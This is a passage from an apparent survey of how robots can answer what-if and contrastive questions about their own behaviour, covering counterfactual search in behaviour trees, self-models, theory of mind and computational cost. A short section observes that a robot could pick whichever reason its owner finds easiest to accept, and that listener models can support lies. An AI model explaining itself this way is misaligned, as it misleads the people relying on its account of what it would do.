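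The designer still has to list what each node at the end of a branch reads, what it can change, and which actions it can choose. The designer must also supply a state model, which describes how things in the world affect one another, for example that a tired user answers more slowly. But nobody has to describe how a node chooses, because the search can run the node on different inputs to get its decisions. This is only safe if running the node doesn't also move the robot, so Love and colleagues have each node first make its decision and then carry it out.

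The search takes a question of the form "why A and not B?" and collects every variable upstream of the one being asked about. It changes these one at a time, works out the consequences, and keeps each change that produces B. If no single change does, it tries pairs, then larger combinations, up to a set limit. In one example, a robot leads memory exercises, and a caregiver asks why it ended the task instead of repeating the sequence of symbols. The robot replies that the user's frustration was at 0.8, and that at 0.7 or lower it would have repeated the sequence.

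Love and colleagues set out to answer contrastive questions, but the same operation also answers what-if questions. Setting "someone is on the floor" to true in the tree above makes the check succeed, so "respond" runs and returns a decision, such as speaking to the person. They also describe earlier work by others that uses a behaviour tree's structure to answer questions such as what the robot will do next if its current action succeeds.

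To test the method, the researchers ran a tree from one starting state, changed a single variable, and ran it again. They then asked the method why the two runs first diverged where they did, and checked whether its answers included the changed variable. Of 1,800 such comparisons on randomly generated trees, 687 produced a difference in behaviour, and the method found the changed variable every time, within 0.4 seconds. It did equally well on the simulated memory exercise, a much bigger problem with 33 tree nodes and 26 state variables, where 196 of 200 comparisons showed a difference. Two language models given the same information as text named the right variable in between 6 and 53 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. Both models were small enough to run on one desktop machine, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence of what the largest models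 could do.

The perfect score is useful but less impressive than it sounds. In the memory exercise, the state model corresponded to the rules of the simulation that produced the behaviour, so the test shows that the search works when the state model is right. It can't show whether a designer's beliefs about a real user's frustration are right. The method also passes the test if the changed variable appears anywhere among its answers, and in the memory exercise it returned as many as 37.

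Love and colleagues state the assumptions behind their guarantee. Every answer is correct within the model, but it is correct about the robot only if the tree and the world are deterministic, the lists and the state model are accurate, and the steps between the values tried are fine enough. If someone forgets to list one of a node's outputs, the method usually won't return nonsense, but it will omit some true reasons without warning.

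### Asking about many situations at once

People often want to know the general rule behind a robot's behaviour rather than the explanation for a single case. Someone who works beside a robot may ask "when do you wave?", and a list of thousands of situations would not help her. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents a system built to answer such questions.

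The system first matches the question to one of a few templates, such as "when do you do …?", "what do you do when …?" or "why didn't you do …?", and fills in the blank. It then finds the states that fit. For "when do you wave?" these are the states in which the controller selects waving. Finally, to describe these states, it looks for a short combination of yes-or-no properties that holds in all of them and in no others. A programmer has written the properties and paired them with phrases.

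To illustrate the compression, suppose the vocabulary has just three properties: someone is facing the robot, someone is within 3 metres, and the hall is noisy. Of the eight possible combinations, the robot waves in only the two where someone is facing it and is within 3 metres, one with noise and one without. Noise makes no difference to the action, so the system can drop it and say "I wave when someone is facing me and is within 3 metres." The same principle applies with dozens of properties, and a standard method for shortening logical formulas simplifies the description.

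"What do you do when …?" is close to a what-if question, except that it covers a class of situations. The "why didn't you …?" template handles a contrastive question by comparing the present state with those in which the robot takes the action. Programmers write the templates, the properties and the phrases, and they don't need to look inside the controller to do so. Hayes and Shah demonstrated the system on hand-written conditional logic and on policies that robots had learned by trial and error, some stored in neural networks.

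A short answer matches the controller less closely. If two states differ only in pose confidence, and the vocabulary has no word for pose confidence, the same description covers both, even if the robot waves in one and not in the other. The description also covers states that the system never examined. If none of the states it collected contains a person on the floor, an unqualified sentence about what the robot does "when someone is nearby" will seem to apply to a fall, even though it was never tested on one.

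### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

Explaining an agent like the coffee-fetcher from the first section usually begins with a log. In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021) describe a log that stores the agent's past mental states and actions, from which an algorithm selects the beliefs and goals for the explanation. For *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020) built a prototype of this kind for robots programmed in the agent language Gwendolen. It finds an explanation in the trace of what the program did, then translates it into English using a dictionary that someone has to write for each application.

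In Winikoff's method, what counts as a reason depends on the type of each branching point in the tree of goals and plans. If the agent may choose freely among options, the explanation includes the conditions that ruled out the others. If it must try options in a fixed order, only the failure of the earlier ones matters. If no two options can ever be available at the same time, the explanation need not mention the others.

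For a contrastive question, the method leaves out the parts common to both actions. It also leaves out the requirements of earlier steps, on the assumption that a person who asks about this action found everything before it unremarkable. If she doesn't name an alternative, the method goes through every action that the agent could have begun with instead and combines the reasons. Winikoff used 1,000 random trees to test how much this shortens the explanation. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the typical contrastive one stopped growing.

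The method answers only plain and contrastive why-questions about the past. Most of what it needs is already in the agent's program, though the English wording must be added by hand. Its explanations match the controller well on goals and conditions, which come from the program and its record, but are less reliable on preferences. When two options were open and the agent took one, the explanation is that the agent valued that one more, even if it simply took whichever plan its programmer had typed first. Winikoff notes that programmers can make this more precise by adding the value of each option to the tree.

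None of this machinery is necessary for a what-if question. To find out where the coffee robot would go if Ann were in her office, one adds the belief that she is in and runs the agent's own procedure for selecting a plan. The program then produces the comparison between Ann's office and the kitchen that was missing from this morning's explanation. The direct approach works best here because the imagined situation differs from the real one by a single belief, which the program can already represent.

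### Interviewing a robot from the outside

All these methods assume that someone can call the controller, record its choices or read its plans. A robot's buyer may be unable to do any of these, but the manufacturer may supply a simulator that runs the robot's software. Pulkit Verma, Siddharth Srivastava and their colleagues have developed a way to "interview" robots and other agents that plan, using such a simulator to question them as black boxes.

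The interviewer is a program. It proposes a starting situation and a series of actions, and the robot's simulator returns how far the robot got and what the situation was when it stopped. The interviewer uses many of these replies to work out what each action requires and what it changes. It chooses questions whose answers will rule out some of the remaining explanations. For example, if earlier replies haven't shown whether the robot can lift a cup when its gripper is already full, the interviewer proposes that case, and either reply rules out one of the two possibilities.

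In the terms of the coffee example, these are outcome questions. The interviewer chooses the actions, so it learns what the robot *can* do, and a robot that can call for help may still never choose to. To learn what the robot *would* do, the interviewer has to set up the situation, let the robot's software choose the action, and record the choice. A person still has to supply the vocabulary the interviewer uses to describe situations and a way to check each term against the simulator. The results describe the simulated robot and apply to the real one only if the manufacturer kept the simulator up to date. They also leave out any distinction that the vocabulary can't express.

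### From one decision to the next

A call to the controller returns one action. After that action the situation is different, and the controller has no means of producing the new one. In symbols, $a_0 = \pi(s_0)$ gives the robot's first action, but the next situation is

$$s_1 = f(s_0, a_0, h_0),$$

where $h_0$ is whatever the people nearby do in the meantime and $f$ stands for the workings of the world. The robot's second action is $\pi(s_1)$. Questioning the controller gives exact access to $\pi$ and none to $f$ or $h_0$.

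This hardly matters for the greeting robot, because people would mostly want to know whom it chooses to greet. But the answer "I would greet B" holds only for one moment. With A at 0.225 and B at 0.24, either of them could reverse the order by shifting their feet, and a person who had been told that the robot would greet B might see it turn back to A.

After a fall, how the person responds to the robot matters a great deal. She can hear the robot's first action and then supply the next situation herself, by asking "and if I didn't answer?" The program then queries the controller again with that situation included. This is slow, and she has to think of the possible situations, but she probably knows more than any simulator about how she would behave on the floor. It also avoids a long prediction in which an early mistake affects every later step.

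The other solution is to have a program compute $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on, which makes that program a simulator. A rollout is then repeated direct questioning, with the simulator supplying each new situation, so the two positions differ less than they first seemed to. Researchers who began with direct questions have been moving towards simulation. Love and colleagues suggested in 2024 that it might capture causal relations missing from their graph, and Marfil and colleagues think that a robot may need a simulator to imagine what could have caused an unexpected perception. The model in the behaviour-tree method covers a single tick, but follow-up questions can extend to earlier ticks because the robot has a record of them. Extending them to later ticks, which have no record, would require the state model to predict the person's behaviour.

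How much of this an owner needs depends on her question. She can call the controller once with the inputs for a person on the floor, and if its first action is to carry on vacuuming, she has learned the most important thing.

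## The theory-of-mind requirement and the replies to it

A critic can accept that the controller will return an action for a person on the floor but deny that this answers the question "What would you do if I fell down?" The critic argues that the robot has to predict its own behaviour and also the questioner's, because its later actions depend on whether she replies, gets up or waves it away. It also has to work out which fall she means and what she already believes about the robot, or its answer may be true but tell her nothing new. People do all this with a theory of mind, so the critic concludes that a robot would need one too.

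The published versions of this argument focus on the listener. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, require a robot to estimate how its user predicts its behaviour, compare that estimate with its own decision-making model, and tell the user what she needs to know. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, say that any artificial agent that works with people needs, at a minimum, an approximate model of the person's tasks and goals and another of what the person thinks the agent's tasks and goals are. They write that an explanation "is not a soliloquy", and note that a doctor explains the same diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague.

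These arguments are about explanations in general. For what-if questions, Marfil and colleagues set a lower requirement. They think that, in the simplest version, the robot must be able to build a plan by chaining actions whose preconditions hold, which involves no model of the person asking.

Whether the requirement holds also depends on how theory of mind is defined. Winfield uses a broad definition from Carruthers and Smith, which requires only the ability to explain and predict actions. Under this definition, a robot that correctly predicts its own response to a fall has some theory of mind, however it makes the prediction, so the requirement is true by definition. Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2020), in *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation*, use the older definition of Premack and Woodruff, who introduced the term in the 1970s. They held that an agent exercises theory of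 mind if it attributes mental states to itself and others. Only this version of the requirement is worth arguing about, because a robot might predict its own actions without attributing mental states to anyone.

Winfield's robots give some reason to think so. He did not set out to build a theory of mind in any of his experiments, and he writes that he and his colleagues recognised the connection only afterwards.

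### Three things people call a self-model

The demand that a robot predict itself usually becomes a demand for a self-model, and researchers use that phrase for at least three different things:

- **A runnable copy of the controller.** Winfield's simulator contains one. It takes the inputs and internal state of an imagined situation and returns an action.
- **A learned predictor.** This is a separate program that has learned from records of the robot's behaviour what the robot tends to do. Winfield cites work by Rabinowitz and colleagues in which one simulated agent watches another and learns to predict it. The same technique, applied to a robot's own records, would produce a predictor of this kind.
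- **A statement of goals and beliefs.** The robot represents what it wants and what it takes to be true, in a form that it can put into words. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), a household robot puzzles its user by driving to the dishwasher. The explanation gives the belief that set off the action (the dishwasher door is closed) and the intention behind it (to open the door).

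When queried about the fall, the copy might return "drive to the sofa, then speak", and the learned predictor might return "approaches, with 80 per cent probability". The statement might be "I want you to be safe", which mentions no action and fits almost anything the robot could do next.

They also fail in different ways. A copy gives a false answer if its input describes the wrong situation. A learned predictor's answers about falls are guesses if its training examples include none. A stated goal may not explain the robot's behaviour if the program that writes the sentence has no connection to the program that moves the robot.

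### Matching the self-model to the controller

A vacuum cleaner that turns whenever its bumper touches something takes the action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$. Running the policy $\pi$ with the wheels disconnected is enough to predict that action, so talk of a self-model adds nothing here.

Counterfactual questions are slightly harder to answer when the robot has memory. Suppose a care robot checks on a resident who has been silent for a while, but leaves her alone for the rest of the day once she has sent it away twice. Its action is now $\pi(s, m)$, where $m$ includes the number of times she has sent it away. If she asks what it would do if she fell now, the program can copy the present value of $m$. If she asks about tonight, the value isn't known yet, but the program can run the copy of the policy with each possible count and answer, "I would come and check, unless you had already sent me away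 twice." For a learned predictor with only camera images as input, the same scene would sometimes be followed by a visit and sometimes not, and it would report the difference as chance.

An answer that covers many steps needs a rollout, and the simulator has to include the robot's body as well as the room. The critic is therefore right that the robot needs a model of itself in addition to its controller. Suppose one wheel sticks. If the simulator leaves out the fault, the copied controller sends the simulated robot to the sofa while the real one drives in a circle. A learned model is useful here. Winfield describes a four-legged robot, built by Bongard and colleagues, that learned the shape of its own body and, after damage, learned the new shape and recovered. It modelled neither its surroundings nor its own choices, and it did not need beliefs or desires to learn its shape. Knowing that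 a wheel sticks likewise requires a model of a physical object, not of a mind.

If a controller makes random choices, no self-model can predict which action the robot will take unless it also has the random numbers. Running a copy of the controller repeatedly shows how often each action occurs, but can easily miss rare behaviour. If the controller backs away from a fallen person 5 per cent of the time, there is about a 36 per cent chance that 20 runs will never show it ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). It takes 59 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

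The hardest case is a robot that keeps learning. A copy of the controller made today predicts what today's controller would do, but she may fall in March, after the controller has changed in ways that depend on everything the robot has encountered since. A predictor trained on past behaviour does worse, since some of its examples come from controllers the robot no longer uses. Stated goals stay accurate longest, because the robot may still have the goal of keeping her safe after it has completely changed how it pursues that goal, but they were the least informative to begin with. The practical remedy is to treat each answer as valid only for the current controller. The robot can store the question, run it again after each update, and tell her if the answer has changed.

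Prediction does not require the robot to describe its own goals and beliefs in any of these cases. An agent such as the coffee-fetcher, whose program is written in terms of beliefs and goals, only seems to be an exception, because adding the belief that Ann is in her office is just how one sets its input. For that agent, the copy and the statement draw on the same data, so its stated reasons deserve more weight than most.

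A learned predictor is worth using when nobody can query the controller, for instance because it runs on the manufacturer's computers or takes too long to respond. Some learned systems might also be able to predict their own choices in words, but experiments would have to test this.

### Running a decision process without a theory of it

The critic may reply that a copy of the controller is still a theory of the robot. Philosophers and psychologists have argued over nearly the same point about people since the 1980s. According to *theory theory*, people predict one another by applying a body of information, perhaps unconscious, about how minds work. According to *simulation theory*, they run their own decision-making on pretend beliefs and desires and see what decision results.

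Nichols, Stich and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* with a man called Sven, who believes that all Italians like pasta and has just been told that Maria is Italian. To predict what Sven will say if asked whether Maria likes pasta, one could consult a theory of how people draw inferences. One could also reason from Sven's two beliefs, reach the conclusion that Maria likes pasta, and ascribe it to Sven without believing it oneself. Simulating Sven this way requires the ability to reason, but no information about how people reason.

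Similarly, a robot can run its own controller on an imagined fall to predict what it would do, without any information about how the controller chooses. A pocket calculator can likewise show what it would display for 7 × 8 without containing a theory of calculators. If simulation theory is at least coherent, then prediction doesn't require a theory of the thing predicted, and the critic's reply fails.

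Nichols and colleagues accept that the idea is coherent but deny that people predict one another's *behaviour* this way. They base their argument on a mistake that people make systematically in such predictions. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, office workers bought $1 tickets in a football pool, and only some could choose their ticket. When Langer later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for more than four times as much as the others. Students who heard a description of the experiment predicted no significant difference.

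Defenders of simulation theory objected that the students had poor pretend inputs, because they had heard about both conditions together and had only a minute or two between learning of the sale and predicting the resale. Nichols and colleagues therefore ran a new version with a $30 lottery. Fifteen people picked one of three tickets and fifteen received one without choosing. They all spent about five minutes judging whether sentences were grammatical, then named a price for their ticket. Two other groups, of 38 and 39 observers, each watched a video of an actor going through one of the conditions and predicted his price.

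| Average price | Chose the ticket | Had no choice |
|---|---|---|
| Asked by Langer's office workers | $8.67 | $1.96 |
| Asked in the new experiment | $6.29 | $1.60 |
| Predicted by observers of the video | $7.82 | $9.37 |
| Predicted, leaving out predictions above $15 | $4.62 | $3.47 |

Neither difference between the observers' predictions was statistically significant. Nichols and colleagues argue that a simulation can go wrong only if the predictor's decision-making differs from the target's or the predictor has supplied the wrong pretend beliefs and desires. They think neither happened here, since observers and ticket-holders came from the same population and the observers had watched everything that happened. Theory theory has an easy explanation, which is that our everyday theory of people doesn't include the effect.

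The experiment is suggestive but doesn't settle the matter. The groups were small, and the predictions did shift in the right direction once the most extreme guesses were removed. The observers also had no ticket of their own. If choosing a ticket makes a person want to keep it, watching a video of someone else choosing may not produce the same desire, in which case the pretend inputs to the observers' simulation were wrong. Nichols and colleagues do find simulation quite plausible as an account of how people predict which sentences others will find grammatical, a task on which these same observers were right 84 per cent of the time.

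For robots, the analysis of error matters more than the result about people. Whatever human brains do, an engineer can make a robot take its decision-making off line by installing a copy of its controller. Both sources of error still apply, but not equally. The copy can differ from the original only if an update reaches one and not the other, while the imagined inputs can be wrong about anything that affects the controller.

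There could be a robot equivalent of the ticket effect. Suppose a learned controller hesitates in dim light, although nobody intended it to. People who ask about a fall don't mention the lighting, so the program assumes daylight and predicts a prompt response, which is wrong at night. An engineer can find the cause, as psychologists can't with people, by recording the robot's real inputs on a dark evening and playing them back through the copy. If the copy hesitates too, the fault was in the imagined inputs.

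Nichols and colleagues' test for telling the two accounts apart also applies fairly well to robots. They reason that if a prediction changes with what the predictor knows about the subject, it comes from stored information and not from simulation. One could therefore add a false page to a robot's manual, stating that it always phones the owner's daughter first. If the robot's what-if answers change but its behaviour does not, the answers came from information about the robot and not from its controller. This test would be worth trying on any robot that speaks through a language model with access to the manual.

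Winfield's simulator combines two kinds of simulation. The copied controller is off-line simulation in the philosophers' sense. The rest resembles what Nichols and colleagues call information-based simulation. Their example is a computer model of a forest fire, which is only as good as its equations about wind and moisture. Winfield acknowledges that the philosopher Alvin Goldman, whose version of simulation theory he adopts, considers computer modelling irrelevant to theory of mind. Winfield disagrees about *artificial* theory of mind, and says he chose simulation theory because it can be built, not because he thinks it is the better account.

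### Predicting the person on the floor

That defence doesn't help the robot predict the people around it. Winfield warns against assuming that a robot that can predict its own behaviour can predict anyone else's. He suggests that it might still use the same mechanism to predict people at the basic level of actions and their consequences, since robots and people both have bodies that sense and affect the same physical world. The robot might then predict where a person will walk, but probably not whether she will be too embarrassed to accept help.

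How much the robot has to predict depends on how far ahead its answer goes. To predict its first action after the fall, it needs to know her position and posture but nothing about her mind. Its later actions depend on what she does, which sometimes depends on what she believes. Suppose the robot has silently called an ambulance. She doesn't know this, so she starts to crawl towards the telephone. A model that contains only the facts of the scene (help is coming, moving hurts) would wrongly predict that she stays where she is.

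A designer could handle this case by having the robot represent her false belief, or by giving it a rule such as "people who have not heard that help is coming may try to reach a phone" and a record of what it has said aloud. It is unclear whether the rule attributes a belief to her or merely serves the same purpose. Winfield's rescue robot similarly labels the other agent "irresponsible" or "responsible". He describes a change of label as the robot modifying its belief about the other agent, and elsewhere explains the default setting as assuming that the other agent is unaware of danger, though one stored label is enough for both.

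The robot can also decline to predict her and describe each possibility. This works for one or two uncertainties, but if the robot doesn't know whether she will reply, whether she can get up, or whether she has a phone within reach, there are already eight cases, and few people would listen to them all. A model of the person helps the robot choose which cases to mention. It doesn't have to be a model of her mind, and counts of what people usually do in such situations might work as well.

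### What the listener already believes

The published arguments are most persuasive about the listener. Shvo and colleagues give the example of three housemates whose floor is wet because rain came through a hole in the roof. Bob knows about the hole but slept through the rain. Tom saw the rain but has been away and doesn't know about the hole. Mary explains the wet floor to Bob by telling him that it rained, and to Tom by telling him about the hole. If she had swapped the explanations, neither man would have learned anything, and both would have remained puzzled.

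Their formal account captures what Mary gets right. A statement $\alpha$ explains a fact $\beta$ to person $i$ if

$$[\alpha]_i\,(B_i\beta \land \neg B_i\bot),$$

which means that after $i$ has revised her beliefs to take in $\alpha$, she believes $\beta$ and does not believe a contradiction. Whether this holds depends on what she believed before and on how she revises her beliefs, so a speaker who wants to choose $\alpha$ well must have some idea of both.

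Shvo and colleagues also prove that the speaker sometimes need not reason about the listener. If two agents have the same beliefs, and would still have the same beliefs after any series of revisions, then whatever explains a fact to one explains it to the other, so the speaker can check an explanation against its own beliefs. Two identical robots with a shared memory might meet this condition, but a robot and its owner never will.

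A what-if answer avoids the requirement more simply. This follows from their definition, although they don't discuss it. Let $\beta$ be "the robot would call for help". The owner has asked what the robot would do, not why, so the answer is $\beta$ itself. If she accepts what the robot tells her, she will believe $\beta$ after hearing it, whatever she believed about robots beforehand. Similarly, if Mary had only wanted to tell her housemates that the floor was wet, she would not have needed to know anything about the rain, the roof or what her housemates believed about them.

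Modelling the listener's beliefs becomes important when the answer surprises her and she wants the reason. Even then, she will often reveal the relevant belief by asking. In Sakai and Nagai's main example, a man asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink and it heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. When he asks why, he is presumably assuming that there is a cold one in the refrigerator. A good reply is that his younger brother drank it this morning. If the robot couldn't guess his assumption, it could ask what he had expected, or he could ask the contrastive question of why it went to the pantry instead of the refrigerator.

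There is also a danger in attending too closely to the listener. Shvo and colleagues' definition doesn't require the explanation $\alpha$ to be true. If Bob would believe that a pipe had burst, then the burst pipe explains the wet floor to him, whether or not it happened. A robot that chose its reasons only by their effect on its owner's beliefs could end up giving whichever reason she found easiest to accept. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that the mental models that support explanation can also support lies.

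### Model reconciliation and the missing green cup

Researchers in automated planning have turned the concern with the listener's beliefs into a method called *model reconciliation*. The robot has a model of the world and of what it can do, and an estimate of the user's model of both. When its behaviour puzzles the user, it searches for the differences between the two models that explain her confusion and tells her what they are.

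Estimating the user's model is the difficult part. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) consider it unrealistic to assume that a robot knows the user's model, because no user of an assistive robot wants to list everything she believes. Their robot, a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments, estimates the model from the user's question.

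In their example, the user asks why the robot cannot grasp a greenish cup. A language model picks out the object and the action. The program then checks four places in turn:

1. The database of objects that the robot knows in general. If cups were missing from it, the explanation would be that the robot doesn't know what a cup is.
2. The list of actions that are possible now. If grasping the cup were on it, the user would be mistaken, and the robot would reply that it can.
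3. The model of the present scene. The program finds no green mug there, so the robot explains that it doesn't see one, and the search ends.
4. The list of actions that some unmet condition is blocking, which would matter if the robot had seen the mug. If the action were on the list, the explanation would be the condition, for example that the robot must first be holding the bottle it is to pour from. If it were not, the explanation would be that nobody has trained the robot to do it.

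If the user then insists that the mug is there, the same language model, which can also interpret images, searches the camera picture for it and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the program adds the mug to the robot's model of the scene, and the user steers the arm towards the mug to show where it is.

The robot never had a full model of her. It inferred from her question only that she believed there was a green cup it should be able to grasp. A what-if question carries similar information. Someone who asks "what would you do if I fell in the bath?" probably assumes that the robot can get into the bathroom. If the doorway has a step the robot can't climb, the answer should mention it. A program could find the step by checking each place in the question against the robot's map, much as Besch and colleagues check each object. Their procedure was designed for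 questions about why something can't be done, so someone would have to extend it to what-if questions.

*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* uses an even simpler user model to decide when to explain. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions that the user has seen follow it. Before doing something that isn't on the list, the robot explains the new action and then adds it. The lists start empty, so it explains everything once. The method assumes that the user never needs the same explanation twice, which seems optimistic, but it shows how little a user model needs to contain to be of some use.

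A more ambitious approach is to have a language model play the part of the user. *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) examines robots that consult a language model about how a human observer would interpret their behaviour. In one case the observer has only a blurred view of the robot, so she can't tell whether it is making its intentions clear, and the language model should account for this. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, summarise the study as showing that such models can be useful tools but are not reliable at theory of mind. The original study dates from early 2024, and newer models may well do better.

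### Beliefs about beliefs

Sometimes one party misunderstands what the other believes. *Counterfactual Explanations for Better Grounding* (Simmons, 2025) describes a person teaching a robot to sort cards. The rule is that diamonds go in bin 1 and squiggles in bin 2. The teacher has put several red diamonds in bin 1 and thinks the rule is now obvious. But the robot has seen only red diamonds there, so as far as it can tell, the rule may be about colour.

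The teacher believes that the rule is about shape, while the robot is undecided between shape and colour. The teacher also falsely believes that the robot has understood, which is a *second-order* belief, or a belief about a belief. A robot that represented only its own uncertainty could say "I'm unsure if the primary class is color." In the system that Simmons describes, the robot also estimates what the teacher thinks it has learned. When it detects that the teacher wrongly sees confirmation, it first acknowledges that she is trying to show it that diamonds belong in bin 1, and then says that it is still unsure about colour. She then knows to show it a diamond that isn't red.

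People attribute second-order beliefs to robots too, including robots that probably have none. Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, showed 155 people a video of a man trying to trick a humanoid robot, Pepper. He moved a ball from under a blue cup to under a red one while the robot was looking away. Nineteen per cent of the viewers explained the robot's behaviour by saying it believed the man was deceiving it. In a task about dividing resources, those viewers were also less willing to accept offers from the robot that they considered unfair.

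This is a problem for what-if answers. An owner might ask, "What would you do if I pretended to fall?" If the controller cannot represent pretence, it will receive the same inputs as for a genuine fall, and the correct answer is "I would call for help." The robot can give that answer without any beliefs about the owner's beliefs. But a listener like those in the 19 per cent might take it to mean that the robot would recognise the pretence and play along. It would be better to add "because I could not tell the difference." A designer who notices that the controller has no input for pretence can write that clause in advance, so the robot need not work out what the owner is likely to assume.

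### Objections to the concept itself

Some of the strongest criticism of the theory-of-mind requirement comes from people who work on robots' social abilities. Bauer and colleagues applied seven criteria for good explanations to eight studies of theory of mind in human-robot interaction. All eight studies involved tests with people, but none checked fidelity.

Their scoring was crude. A study passed on both brevity and plausibility if it included any evaluation with people, and on both stability and consistency if it had at least 100 participants, so most of the passes mean little. One of the eight studies, by Banks, investigated whether people attribute minds to robots, so it presumably had no explanation to check. The absence of fidelity tests matters more than the passes, because several of the other studies report that people found robots with theory-of-mind abilities more helpful or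 more trustworthy. A robot that tailors what it says to the listener may well earn more trust, but those studies would not have detected whether what it said about itself was false.

Elmadagli and Renoux (2026), in *Theory of Whose Mind?*, go further and argue that robotics should drop the concept of theory of mind. They point out that researchers use the term for many different abilities and don't agree on a definition. The usual measure is the false-belief task, in which a child must predict that someone will look for an object where she wrongly believes it is. Elmadagli and Renoux cite evidence that higher scores on this task do not correlate with better social adjustment, as rated by parents and teachers. Much of the theory also grew out of the claim that autistic people lack this ability. Elmadagli and Renoux cite a detailed review in which Gernsbacher and Yergeau conclude that the claim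 fails empirically. Sreedharan and colleagues repeat a cautious form of the claim in their preface, when they name children on the autism spectrum as a possible exception to normal development.

They favour instead the view of the autistic scholar Damian Milton that non-autistic people have difficulty reading autistic people, as well as the reverse. A care robot with a built-in model of how a typical person behaves would have the same difficulty with anyone who isn't typical, and its users will include many people with disabilities. If a woman rarely speaks, the robot might mistake her silence for unconsciousness, and then give her a wrong account of what it would do if she fell.

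Elmadagli and Renoux overreach when they say that nobody can read minds. The biases they cite show only that people do it inaccurately. Several of their other points concern how psychologists measure the ability and leave open whether it exists. But their practical conclusion is moderate. They agree that a robot working with people needs to handle false beliefs and take account of what others can see. They argue that engineers can build these abilities one by one, and some have done so without mentioning theory of mind. If they are right, we should ask which particular abilities a robot's answer to a what-if question depends on, rather than whether the robot has a theory of mind.

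### The requirement that survives

To answer a counterfactual question, the robot must be able to run its controller, with the right internal state, on a situation the asker would recognise as the one she meant. If the answer covers more than one action, the robot also needs a model of its body and surroundings, and it must either predict the people in the scene or say where the answer depends on them. This is demanding, but the robot can do it without attributing beliefs or desires to itself, and often without attributing them to anyone else.

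The best remaining argument for requiring theory of mind rests on the phrase "the one she meant", since knowing which fall she has in mind means knowing something about her mind. The robot can usually find out by describing the situation back to her and asking, "Do you mean here in the kitchen, while I am charging?" She corrects the description if it is wrong, and the program then runs the corrected version. This leaves interpretation to the person, who is better at it. It will not work well for someone with dementia, who may agree to any description. In that case, the robot or its designers need a better idea of what she is likely to mean.

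A model of the user's beliefs is also useful when she has asked nothing. Simmons describes a way for a robot to teach people its behaviour through examples. The program estimates what the learner has worked out, shows her cases in which the robot behaves differently from what she would expect, and uses tests to correct the estimate. A care robot could use the same method to choose which what-if answers to volunteer. A robot that only answers questions needs no such estimate, but its owner may never ask about the things she is most dangerously wrong about. For example, she has no reason to ask whether it would phone her daughter if she is already certain that it would.

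## How the size of the domain limits the answers

The other main objection to robots that answer what-if questions is that the method works only in small domains. A home has far more possible situations than a corridor with five other robots in it, and every further detail that can vary multiplies the number again. Critics therefore call the problem intractable, a word that runs together five different costs:

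- answering one what-if question
- searching for the smallest change that would flip a decision, which a counterfactual explanation needs
- summarising what the robot does across all situations
- filling in what a question leaves unsaid
- building a simulator that can represent the imagined scene at all

These amounts of computation grow at very different rates. Suppose a robot describes its surroundings with $n$ yes-or-no features, such as whether someone is on the floor. There are $2^n$ full situations and $3^n$ partly described ones, because a partial description can mark each feature as yes, mark it as no, or leave it out. The last column of the table assumes that a computer processes one item per millisecond.

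| What a program might go through | 10 features | 30 features | Time for 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full situation | 1 | 1 | 1 millisecond |
| Every change to one, two or three features | 175 | 4,525 | 4.5 seconds |
| Every full situation, $2^n$ | 1,024 | 1.07 billion | 12 days |
| Every partly described situation, $3^n$ | 59,049 | $2.06 \times 10^{14}$ | 6,500 years |

### Answering one question

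A controller doesn't need to go through every possible situation to act in one, and neither does a program that queries it. Going from 30 yes-or-no features to 60 squares the number of possible situations but only doubles the number of inputs. The same holds for robots that work from camera images. Even a black-and-white picture 100 pixels square has 10,000 yes-or-no features, so the number of possible pictures has over 3,000 digits, yet a neural network turns any one of them into an action in a single pass. Larger domains may need larger networks, which run more slowly, but the running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of features.

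A rollout takes more computation because the program has to simulate every step. The number of rollouts grows exponentially only if the program tries to cover everything a person might do. If the person can respond in three ways at each of ten steps, there are $3^{10} = 59,049$ possible courses of events. At ten seconds of computing each, roughly what Winfield's engine might need for ten seconds of behaviour, running them all would take almost a week.

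Sampling avoids this. The program runs 400 rollouts, draws each of her responses at random according to how likely it is, and counts how often the robot calls for help. If the true proportion is $p$, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{400}} \le 0.025,$$

or 2.5 percentage points at most. The formula does not contain the number of possible situations, so the estimate is as precise for a house as for a corridor. At ten seconds each, the 400 rollouts take 67 minutes, which is too slow for conversation but fast enough for a question that the robot can answer the next day.

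Sampling can still miss rare behaviour. If the robot does something dangerous once in a thousand rollouts, 400 rollouts will miss it about 67 per cent of the time ($0.999^{400} \approx 0.67$). Reducing that risk to 5 per cent takes 2,995 rollouts, or a little over eight hours. Robotics researchers already sample on roughly this scale. *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (2026), which is about training robot arms, evaluates each task on 675 simulated episodes. That many independent runs would still miss a one-in-a-thousand event about half the time. A designer who suspects a particular rare event, such as a flat battery during a fall, can start a rollout from that situation, so the events that sampling misses are mostly those that nobody suspected.

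A precise estimate can also mislead. Suppose the robot calls for help only if the person doesn't reply, and the designer assumes that nine people in ten will reply. The robot will then call for help in about 10 per cent of rollouts. If only half of people who fall reply, the true figure is 50 per cent, and running more rollouts only makes the wrong figure more precise.

### Searching for the smallest change

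Finding a counterfactual explanation is harder than answering a what-if question, because the program isn't given a situation to test. It has to find one in which the robot would have acted differently, preferably one that differs very little from the actual situation.

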